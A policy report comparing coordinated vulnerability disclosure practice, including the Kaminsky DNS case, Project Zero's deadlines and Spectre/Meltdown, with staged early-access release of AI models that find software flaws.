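# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure embargoes as a template for releasing AI capabilities

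## How coordinated disclosure works and what would carry over to AI

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishing it only later. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone break its security, and an exploit is a working method or program for using that flaw. This custom did not exist in the early years of computer security. Four Comcast employees recount in a policy paper for Aspen Digital that researchers sometimes posted flaws straight to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, vendors sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. The custom developed from the late 1980s around the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University and has since been formalized in international standards.

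AI companies now face a similar choice about releasing whole models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human intervention (Lbath, Suri et al., *SoK*, 2026). The company gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The Comcast paper argues that such early access should follow public rules modelled on vulnerability disclosure.

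### From discovery to an installed fix

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A finder, who may be an academic, a hobbyist or a company's own tester, writes up the flaw and sends it to the vendor, the organisation that makes the product. In open-source software the report often goes to a maintainer, the person or small group that keeps a program working and accepts fixes to it. The recipient checks that the problem is real and decides how urgent it is compared with other work in the queue. Someone then writes and tests a fix, usually a patch, and the finder confirms that it works. On release day the vendor publishes the patch with a warning, normally under a CVE record, a numbered entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Most users install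 the patch only after this. The full technical details, which are enough for others to reproduce the attack, may come out with the patch or some weeks later.

There is often a distributor, such as a Linux distribution, between maintainer and user. It packages other people's programs and has to prepare its own copy of each patch. According to CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, the people who write the patch usually hear of a flaw first and distributors can hear later, since nobody downstream can do much until a patch exists. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or the US agency CISA finds the affected vendors, helps with the analysis and warns the public. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that one party can hold several roles. A cloud company that writes and runs its own software, for example, is both vendor and user, so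 it can fix its machines before anyone outside hears of the flaw.

The danger continues after a patch is released, and in one respect it grows, because attackers compare the old code with the new to work out what the patch repairs. This creates a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having installed it. The gap can be long. Lbath and colleagues note that large organisations sometimes need over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their computers.

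### Deadlines, embargoes and the alternatives

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder publishes a flaw whether or not a fix exists. The finder sets it alone, commonly at 90 days after the report, to press a vendor who might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. CERT/CC agrees that nobody needs to wait indefinitely for a vendor that makes no progress.

An embargo is an agreement among everyone told of a flaw to say nothing until a set date, so that they can act together. If five companies ship the same faulty code and one of them patches it early, attackers can learn from that patch how to break into the systems of the other four companies' customers. One person can enforce a disclosure deadline by threatening to publish the flaw, but an embargo holds only if every party keeps it.

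CERT/CC illustrates how the risk of a leak grows with the number of parties in an embargo. If each party independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, the chance that all *n* parties stay silent is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 99% for 10 parties, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in the logging library Log4j in 2021, and at the same leak rate a group that size would have about a 19% chance of keeping the secret. The leak rate is only illustrative, and it is optimistic because every vendor has several people working on the case. CERT/CC recommends keeping embargoes short to reduce the risk, but it also observes that cases with more parties and products tend to take longer to resolve. The cases that need long embargoes therefore tend to be the ones where a long embargo is riskiest.

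Some finders skip the private phase and publish everything at once, a practice called full disclosure. They reason that attackers may already know about the flaw and that users can defend themselves only against flaws they have heard of. The opposite policy is permanent secrecy, in which the finder tells nobody and keeps the flaw for use. Intelligence agencies do this with some of the flaws they find. The US government uses a review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which ones to disclose to the vendor. Slides from a 2017 conference panel by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, put the disclosed share at over 91%. Flaws that are kept secret can still leak. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock*, a study of how often different people find the same flaw, that the WannaCry worm depended on a vulnerability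 leaked from the US National Security Agency.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

In early 2008, while looking for a better way to stream video, the researcher Dan Kaminsky stumbled on a weakness in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as google.com into the numerical addresses of machines. A name server that lacks an address queries another server and accepts a reply only if it carries the right transaction number, one of 65,536. An attacker can try to get a forged reply in before the genuine one by sending many, each with a guess at the number. Servers store the answers they receive for anything from seconds to days, which had given attackers few chances to try this. Kaminsky got around that limit by making the server look up names that do not exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. Each name forces a new lookup and gives the attacker another chance, and one successful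 forgery could redirect everything the server would have sent to google.com. Test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

The weakness lay in the design of DNS, so nearly every maker's DNS software had it. On 31 March engineers from the main suppliers met in secret at Microsoft's campus; some had boarded their flights without knowing what the bug was. As a stopgap, they agreed that servers would send each query from a random port, so that a forger had to guess the port as well as the transaction number. This cut the chance that a single guess would succeed from 1 in 65,536 to roughly 1 in a billion. It also hid exactly what was wrong. Everyone would release on the same day, because any single patch might reveal the flaw. CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors, first with a survey that gave no details and later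 with the full technical account. The patches came out together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, until he could explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference in early August.

The flaw stayed secret for fourteen weeks before the patch was released, but for only thirteen days afterwards. Administrators complained that they could not weigh a disruptive patch, which misbehaved with some corporate firewalls, against a danger that nobody would describe. Several well-known researchers suspected hype, and Kaminsky won over two of them, including Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, by explaining the flaw in a conference call. Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought silence was the greater harm, read some introductory material and published a guess. On 21 July Matasano confirmed the guess by mistakenly posting an article it had prepared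 for the day of disclosure. The firm took the article down at once, but copies had already spread. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* preserves Kaminsky's response ("Patch. Today. Now.") and Matasano's apology.

In *Responsible Disclosure*, a CERT case study, Faber (2008) measured what happened after the leak. A public exploit appeared two days later, and the first confirmed attacks came a week after that. In one group of name servers, 62% were vulnerable at first. That share fell by about ten percentage points in the first week and about eight in each week after, but patching tapered off after a month with a quarter of the servers still vulnerable. Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked and that the planned 30 days would have been enough. CERT was evaluating its own work, but the data support the narrower point that most operators who were ever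 going to patch did so within a month. A longer embargo would only have postponed the attacks on the remaining quarter.

### When secrecy helps

Keeping a flaw secret prevents attackers who have not found it from using it, but it also leaves users unable to guard against it. Secrecy is worthwhile if few others will find the flaw in the meantime, if a fix exists or somebody can make one, if the group that knows is small enough to stay silent, and if users then install the fix. In Kaminsky's case, a fix was available, but only some users installed it. The case also suggests that others may find a flaw during the embargo, because Flake needed little more than to know that one existed.

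Researchers call it rediscovery when a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret. The two best-known estimates of how often this happens, both from 2017, are far apart. The lower one comes from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. The report covers 207 exploits and the vulnerabilities they used, which a private research group had built up between 2002 and 2016. The vulnerabilities were zero-days, meaning no fix was available. RAND divided the fourteen years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, it calculated the percentage of the flaws then in the set that had become public through someone else, then removed those flaws. The median percentage was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public.

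Herr and colleagues examined more than 2,600 mostly high- and critical-severity flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the cryptographic library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The gap between these results and RAND's is widest in the first three months after a flaw is reported, the period that matters most for an embargo. In that time, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, at least ten times RAND's figure for 90 days.

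Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. RAND started with flaws that a skilled group had chosen for attack and measured how often the public found them. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that people had reported to a vendor, a broader population that includes many easier finds, and measured how often a second report arrived before the patch. RAND's sample is small and still private. The Harvard team probably undercounted, because it could not see criminals, who do not file reports, and it stopped counting when a patch appeared, though some bounty hunters push the count up by submitting the same bug under several names. The higher figures are the better guide for judging an embargo, because an embargoed flaw has been reported to a vendor and still awaits its patch. RAND's number is more relevant to the choice that governments face. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*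 observes that if the agencies' own experience resembles RAND's result, the benefits of prompt disclosure are relatively low.

Both estimates are older than the AI tools that now search for flaws. Coordinated disclosure, in the words of Lbath and colleagues, "presumes that discovery is scarce", an assumption that now holds less well. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, reckoned that people report "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba more than once, though this is one developer's impression of one project. But Bagnall also argued that language models make it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at the same time. On this view, an embargo is still useful for synchronising repairs even where it has become much less useful for hiding flaws.

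### From one flaw to a model that finds flaws

People apply vulnerability disclosure to AI in two ways. The first is ordinary disclosure for a new kind of product, covering faults in AI systems themselves, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting system for these faults, partly because a single fault can affect many developers' models and the finder must currently notify each developer separately. The second, bolder way is to hold back a model's ability to find flaws, giving it to defenders before others can use it.

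The Comcast paper calls its version "Responsible Advanced Access". It calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants owe in return, in what order access widens, who convenes the parties, and who defines the rules. Comcast runs networks and would be a natural candidate for early access, so its employees have a stake in the answers. Still, the paper's main argument against leaving the choice to the developer is sound. No single company knows all the software that telephone networks, power systems and banks depend on. Even CERT/CC, after notifying 1,643 vendors about Log4j, was fairly sure it had missed some.

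Set side by side, the two cases look like this:

| | One flaw | An AI model that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A particular mistake and how to attack it | Use of the model, and every unrepaired flaw it has found |
| Recipients | Those who can repair it: maintainer, other vendors, distributors | Selected defenders, who search their own and other people's code |
| Fix | One patch, or a matched set of patches | A separate patch for each flaw; none for the ability itself |
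| End date | The agreed day, usually when patches are ready | No natural date; the developer widens access, or someone else builds a comparable model |

The columns differ most in the first row. A flaw is a single secret, but a model can find many flaws, each of which needs its own report, repair and release. A risk of rediscovery that is tolerable for one flaw adds up across many. If defenders hold 1,000 unrepaired flaws for 90 days, outsiders would find about nine of them at RAND's rate, 95 at the Chrome rate and 200 at the Android rate. All three rates come from years when people searched without today's models.

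A model is easier to control than a secret in one respect, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can close a user's account, while nobody can take back a secret once it is told. The developer loses this control if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters.

The end date of an embargo is harder to carry over to AI. Kaminsky's group could choose 8 July because the patches would be ready by then. Defenders with an AI model could choose a date in the same way only if the model eventually stopped finding new flaws, at least in the most important code. The evidence on that is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, and another in which discoveries of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits.

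## Fixed deadlines: Google Project Zero and the 90-day rule

Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, sets the same deadline for nearly every flaw it reports instead of choosing one for each. Since 2014, it has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. In November 2026, it decided that AI had made 90 days too long and announced a cut to 30 days by 2028.

### The rule from 2014 to 2025

For over a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors set the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero also kept finding that attackers already knew about some of the flaws it was reporting, so slow fixes were causing harm.

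Other organisations already had disclosure deadlines. In a post extending the 90-day deadline to the whole company, Google (2015) cited 45 days at CERT/CC and 120 days at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Google called its own deadline middle-of-the-road and thought it suited what the industry could then manage. The post also added a 14-day grace period, under which Google would delay disclosure if the vendor named a patch release date within 14 days after the deadline. Google added it because some vendors issue patches once a month, and one such release had been due two days after a deadline expired.

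Under the early rule, Project Zero could publish a flaw's details as soon as a patch came out, which left users little time to install it. In January 2020 it began a trial of holding the details until day 90 in every case. A vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 would give its users 70 days to update. Willis (2020) also hoped that vendors would use the time to repair root causes instead of "papering over the cracks". A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches, and vendors still worried about details appearing before most users had updated.

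The team then adopted "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they met that deadline, gave users another 30 to install it. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches a flaw on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. If no fix was expected, the team still published the details on day 90. Willis conceded that the policy was a slight step back from rapid publication and expected to tighten it to 84+28 in 2022, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

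Vendors get only seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already using, because little secrecy is left to protect. The 2021 policy added a three-day grace period for these cases and, if the vendor fixed the flaw in time, 30 days for users to install the fix before the details are published.

In July 2025 the team started a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of filing it. The notice names the vendor, the product and the deadline but does not describe the flaw. Willis (2025) wanted to shorten what he called the upstream patch gap, such as the delay between a chipmaker having a fix and phone makers shipping it. A phone maker that knows of a report can ask the chipmaker about it. Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, since everyone expects complex software to contain flaws. Halvar Flake did guess Kaminsky's DNS flaw within two weeks of its announcement,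 but he also had a published patch to work from, and the announcement and patch together revealed far more than a notice that reads "Apple, Image Codecs".

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the trial, partly because Google is not a neutral finder. The concern is reasonable. Schoen (2022), a Project Zero member, counted 376 reports under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, and 48% of them went to Microsoft and Apple, which both compete with Google. But Google's own products have the same deadlines. In early November 2026, five of the six overdue flaws listed in Project Zero's *reporting transparency* were in Google's Pixel phones or Android.

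### Why a vendor waits too long

A vendor pays the whole cost of developing and testing a patch, but its customers suffer most of the losses from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who acts for the public and sets the date for publishing a vulnerability, after which the vendor decides when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, and the coordinator can speed up the release by setting an earlier publication date.

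A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let *s* be the amount a vendor saves by delaying the patch by one more day. It starts large, because rushed work is expensive, and falls over time. While the flaw is secret, users lose *a* per day to attackers who have found it independently. Once the flaw is public but still unpatched, the loss rises to *b* per day. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of either loss.

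- Society does best if the patch comes out when *s* has fallen to *a*.
- Without a deadline, the vendor waits until *s* has fallen to λ*a*.
- After publication, the vendor waits only while *s* is above λ*b*.

Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 100 and λ is 0.2. The patch should come out once a day's delay saves only 10, but a vendor under no pressure waits until the saving is 2. If the coordinator sets the deadline for the day when *s* reaches 10, the vendor will meet it, because missing it would cost 20 a day. A much earlier deadline, when *s* was still 50, would backfire, because the vendor would keep delaying after the details came out and users would lose 100 a day until the patch arrived.

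AI changes each of these quantities. If more attackers find secret flaws independently, *a* rises and the ideal deadline moves earlier. But the extra pressure that publication puts on the vendor also shrinks relative to the harm users already suffer. If *a* is 60 and the other numbers stay the same, the patch should come out when *s* is 60, but a vendor that faces a loss of 20 a day will not release it then. A shorter deadline therefore works only if fast patching also becomes cheaper, which AI tools for writing and testing patches might make possible.

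In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether disclosure speeds up patches. Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they estimated that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once a flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. The faster patching after disclosure supports the assumption that publication puts pressure on vendors, though the threat of publication may have a different effect from publication itself.

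Project Zero found that, over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Some of this gain may have come from vendors delaying work on other people's reports, because the team understands that certain vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

### How long fixes take

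By February 2022, vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws in Schoen's count and declined to fix 14, while 11 were still open. Fixes took 61 days on average from 2019 to 2021, and the yearly average fell from 67 days to 52 over that period. Linux developers took an average of 25 days and Microsoft took 83. About 84% of the fixes arrived within 90 days, and another 10% arrived in the grace period. From its founding to July 2025, Project Zero published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch.

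These figures probably overstate how quickly the industry fixes bugs. Schoen warned that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports with unusual urgency, since the team is known for reliable work and for publishing on time. The team also changes its targets from year to year, so the average may fall because the products are different as well as because vendors are faster.

Lbath and colleagues provide a longer series from another finder, ZDI. In their sample of 1,417 advisories, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

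ZDI's deadline is 120 days, and its medians are just below that. Vendors plausibly plan their work around the deadline, as the model predicts. Microsoft's record with Project Zero is consistent with this. Project Zero's *reporting transparency 2025* lists twelve Windows flaws reported between July and December 2025, and Microsoft fixed seven of them between day 92 and day 103, inside the grace period. Microsoft's monthly release schedule may explain some of this. Either way, a steady median under a steady deadline is little evidence of how fast vendors could work if they had to.

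Google fixes flaws in its Chrome browser more quickly. Lbath and colleagues put its median time to fix flaws reported by outsiders at 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, Google fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. This may be because AI reports describe the problem more completely, or because AI finds flaws that are easier to fix.

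Writing the fix is often the quick part. For open-source browsers, Schoen could separate the time taken to write a patch from the time taken to release it to users:

| Browser | Report to public patch | Public patch to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit (used in Apple's Safari) | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |

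During the middle interval, anyone could read the fix in the source code while users still ran the vulnerable version, so this is when a tool that turns patches into attacks does the most damage. The averages cover only 75 bugs, eight of them in Firefox.

### Himanshu Anand's case against 90 days

In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued that the 90-day window was obsolete. As summarised in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the window depended on four assumptions: only one person has probably found the flaw, anyone else will take a while to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a released patch into an exploit. Anand offered a counterexample to each.

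In April, Anand had reported that an online store let customers complete purchases without paying, then learned that ten others had reported the same flaw within six weeks. Anand asked how many more people had found it and kept quiet. Anand then built a working exploit from a set of patches for React, a widely used web framework, in 30 minutes with a language model's help. The last example was Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw whose five-day embargo failed within hours. Anand wanted vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency as soon as they receive a report.

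The store is a single case, so it shows that rediscovery can happen very fast but not how often it does. The flaw was also an easy one, since the server accepted payment responses without checking that they were genuine. Before these tools existed, Herr and colleagues found that other people had reported 9.5% of Chrome flaws within three months. Repeating that measurement for 2026 would be the best test of Anand's argument, but nobody has done it yet.

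The claim about patches has better support, even though Anand's exploit only crashed a test application. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. It is less clear how attackers have used this ability. For flaws in CISA's catalogue of known attacks, the median time from CVE record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In each of those years, 24% to 30% of the flaws were listed on or before the day of their CVE record. Public exploit code came slightly later in 2026, a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

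Figures from the security company Mandiant look worse. In 2018 and 2019, the first attack it observed on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the patch. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and for 2025 Mandiant estimates that the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch. Most of that fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software. The weeks of safety that Anand says AI has taken away were therefore mostly gone already, at least for the flaws attackers chose to use.

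Vendors still fix flaws at about the old pace under the old deadlines, and recorded attacks have not sped up to match the demonstrations. That counts against calling the practice dead, but it does not show that 90 days is still safe. The harm Anand fears most is an attacker finding an embargoed flaw and using it quietly, which will not appear in any catalogue until somebody notices. ZDI's medians also leave out flaws that vendors never fixed. Lbath and colleagues see two explanations for the flat figures, which their data cannot separate: defenders may have handled many more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that the catalogues capture.

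### The 2026 change

Six months after Anand's post, Project Zero accepted much of the argument. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a rule called "Full X", under which the team publishes every flaw X days after reporting it. The period is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The rule removes the grace period and the 30 days for installation. Silvanovich wrote that several parties are now more likely to find the same flaw, and that an exploit arriving at the same time as the patch is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, withholding details after a patch mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy.

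The other reason is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Before publishing, it will not even decide whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Severity does not change the date, because it affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting still have a separate policy, and the team will continue to make rare exceptions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

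The table shows when details would become public under each version of the rule, assuming the vendor asks for a grace period where one exists.

| Rule | Vendor fixes the flaw on day 40 | Vendor fixes the flaw on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Day 40 | Day 90 |
| February 2015 (grace period added) | Day 40 | Day 100 |
| January 2020 (trial) | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| 2021 (90+30) | Day 70 | Day 120 |
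| November 2026 (Full 90) | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| February 2027 (Full 60) | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| January 2028 (Full 30) | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For a vendor that works quickly, the November rule postpones publication, from day 70 to day 90 in this example. The next two steps are stricter, and most vendors are not ready for them. By 3 November 2026, the 90 days had run out on 46 of the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2026. Vendors had fixed 37 of them within 90 days, but only 21 within 60 and 15 within 30. Most of the 15 were in open-source projects such as Linux and the font library FreeType, and none were in Samsung or Pixel phones. These numbers count a flaw as fixed once the vendor has a patch, which may be before any user receives it. For about 80% of the flaws fixed in 2026, the team lists the date when the fix first reached a user's device as unknown.

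Vendors raised this problem when Project Zero consulted them. They said an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their processes, and that some vendors might give up on a deadline they could not meet. They also feared that engineers would prioritize flaws reported by Project Zero over more serious ones reported by others. In response, Project Zero phased in the change.

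A 30-day limit also weakens the team's 2019 argument that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm. The team said that there were only a handful of such cases and that turning one of its reports into a practical attack took substantial extra work. AI reduces that work. Such cases would also be more common if vendors were no faster in 2028 than they were in 2026, since under a 30-day deadline the team would have published 31 of those 46 flaws before a fix existed.

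## Spectre and Meltdown: a seven-month secret shared across an industry

In June 2017 Project Zero reported a group of processor flaws that no single company could fix. Project Zero extended its usual 90-day deadline by more than four months. Thousands of people worked on repairs in secret until the flaws became public six days before the agreed date. Congress then asked the companies whom they had told and why, and their answers are now public.

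### One design flaw and many repairs

Processors often have to wait for data from memory. Modern processors use that time to guess which instructions come next and run them early, which is called speculative execution. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. But as Communications of the ACM explains, the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect it there because reading it takes less time. Suppose an attacker gets the processor to fetch one of 256 locations, depending on the value of a secret byte. The attacker then times a read from each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

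Meltdown used this trick to let ordinary programs read the protected memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Spectre, which came in two variants, made other programs expose their data. Either could reveal passwords or encryption keys. The risk was greatest in cloud computing, where different customers' programs run on the same machine.

Nobody could replace every processor in use, so several industries had to work on the repair at once. Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm had to work out which of their designs were vulnerable. Intel also had to change its microcode, the updatable instructions inside a chip, and relied on computer makers to deliver the change. Operating system developers had to move kernel memory out of the reach of running programs. Browser makers had to change their software because a malicious web page could deliver the attack, and cloud companies had to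 install the fixes on all their machines. Even then, most of the flaws could be fixed completely only with new hardware.

CERT/CC's Art Manion told the US Senate that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor is "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure among many vendors remains unsolved. He used Spectre and Meltdown as the example (Manion, 2018, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*).

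### From the report to the leak

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, so the standard deadline would have expired on 30 August. AMD told Congress that Google extended it twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January (Nellis, 2018, *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws*). In its letter to the House, Intel (2018) wrote that Google had first consulted the companies working on fixes, and that Intel then made its customers agree to stay silent until the same day. Project Zero's deadline had become an embargo in which the chip makers decided whom to tell.

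The chip makers briefed companies one at a time, and Google's own incident response team didn't find out until 45 days after Horn reported the flaws. SearchSecurity's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018), an account of a conference panel, reports that the chip makers assumed Horn had alerted Google's security staff. According to SC Magazine (2018), Project Zero treats Google like any other vendor and expected Intel to alert them.

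Other participants have supplied more of the timeline. Kim (2018) gave Arm's account to the Senate in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Gleixner (2019), in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, described how the embargo affected the maintainers of Linux for x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make. Further dates come from Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018), The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), and an eWeek report (2018) on a talk by the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman.

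| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero reports the flaws to the chip makers | Kim, SearchSecurity |
| By 11 June | Arm informs the partners that design their own chips on its architecture | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team finds out | SearchSecurity |
| August | Microsoft and Apple find out | Gleixner |
| 25 October | Rumours reach Linux kernel developers | eWeek |
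| Late October | Microsoft shows other companies an attack that works through a browser | SearchSecurity |
| Early November | Chip makers, researchers and a few vendors meet in person | SearchSecurity |
| 3 December | A team in Graz, Austria, finishes its own exploit and writes to Intel | The Verge |
| 21 December | Intel describes Spectre to the x86 maintainers of Linux | Gleixner |
| About Christmas | Developers of the BSD operating systems find out | Edge |
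| 2 January 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, breaks the story | SC Magazine |
| 3 January | Google and the vendors publish | Intel |
| 9 January | Planned date of publication | Intel |

Accounts differ on when the Linux distributors learned of the flaws. According to Gleixner, Red Hat and SUSE learned of them in September, but Christopher Robinson of Red Hat said that the company's security team had no official word until the end of November. Both could be true if Intel first briefed a few Red Hat employees and forbade them to tell their colleagues.

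The team at Graz University of Technology waited nine days for a reply from Intel, then learned that the company already knew about the flaws. The team was one of several groups that had found them independently. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Adelaide and the companies Cyberus Technology and Rambus also contributed, according to SearchSecurity's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown*. The flaws had been in processors for about two decades before these groups found them within months of each other. Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* quotes Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers, calling this "a crazy coincidence".

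The near-simultaneous discovery of Spectre and Meltdown by separate teams may have been less of a coincidence than it seems. At the panel Edge reported on, the hardware designer Andrew Huang observed that researchers already knew about both speculative execution and timing attacks. Once the underlying ideas are public, several teams can reach the same result at about the same time. The rediscovery rates that RAND and the Harvard team measured are averages over many flaws, so they don't show this kind of bunching. A widely available new AI model might cause more of it by giving many people the same new method at once.

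### How the repair exposed the flaw

Linux developers post each patch to a public mailing list, where others review it before a maintainer merges it into a public repository. The patch gap therefore opens as soon as a developer posts the fix, even if they don't mention security in the patch's description.

Developers posted an early version of kernel page-table isolation (KPTI), the Linux repair for Meltdown, under the name KAISER in October. They cleaned it up and renamed it in November, then merged it gradually in December. The patch also strengthened an existing defence that hides where the kernel sits in memory, which gave them a cover story.

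The patch also slowed computers, which gave outsiders a clue. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, normally blocks changes that slow computers this much, but he let this one through. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on kernel security, described how that looked from outside: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong." *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months* (Willison, 2018) cites an observer who recognised a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline".

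Closed development protected the secret only partly. In November Microsoft put its own version of the change into a test release of Windows, and the researcher Alex Ionescu spotted it. He had to find it in the compiled program, without the source code and discussion that Linux publishes.

An AMD engineer's message to the Linux mailing list then narrowed the search. Jake Williams, the founder of a security consultancy, told SearchSecurity that AMD "basically drew a roadmap to the vulnerabilities". People compared findings on Twitter. Working attack code appeared on 3 January, the day after The Register's story, and the companies brought publication forward to the same day.

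Eric Doerr, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, estimated that thousands of people had worked on the problem and was surprised that it stayed secret for so long. At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate, a group of 2,000 would have about a 14% chance of keeping a secret. But that calculation covers only people who give a secret away. Linux developers had to publish their patches in the ordinary course of their work, and those patches were evidence of the problem. Better discipline among the insiders would not have hidden them.

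Linux developers have continued to argue about whether a public fix is a disclosure. Greg KH (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, quotes the developer Jason Donenfeld, who thought the answer depends on who counts as the public. A company's customers learn little from a fix in the repository, but a skilled attacker can learn a great deal. In 2026, outsiders found clues to other Linux flaws in public commits.

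### Who knew before publication

The chip makers' basic rule was to tell those who could help with a repair. Arm testified that within ten days it informed the companies that design their own chips, because only they could check those designs. Companies that manufacture Arm's finished designs heard in January, since Arm could prepare their repairs for them.

The rule worked worse for software that no single company owns. According to Kroah-Hartman, Intel briefed SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical separately and would not let them talk to each other, so each produced a different solution. Intel never told Oracle, which has its own version of Linux, and it excluded the volunteer-maintained distribution Debian. He said that most of the world runs either Debian or a kernel that users build themselves. Kernel developers heard rumours in October only because another large operating-system vendor had pressed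 Intel to tell them. Intel did not let the Linux companies talk to each other until the last week of December.

The BSD projects, a family of free operating systems, had about eleven days' notice. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, did not suspect malice and noted that community projects lack the business relationships through which vendors hear such news. Manion suggested another possible reason is that coordinators sometimes exclude a project whose disclosure policy is incompatible with a long embargo. That can be a sound reason to delay a warning, but it leaves the project's users exposed because of a policy they may never have heard of.

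How prepared a cloud company was depended largely on its size. Fortune (2018) reported that on the day the flaws were made public, Amazon said it had already protected all but a single-digit percentage of the virtual machines in its main service. Divio, a small hosting company, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Katie McLaughlin, who worked there, told the panel that Divio had kept its customers' sites online in read-only form while it waited for fixes. Jessie Frazelle of Microsoft described an "exclusive club" whose membership rules nobody could see. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, worried that early notice gives large cloud companies a commercial advantage over small ones. The same worry applies to a defenders-first release of an AI model if the selected defenders compete with companies outside the group.

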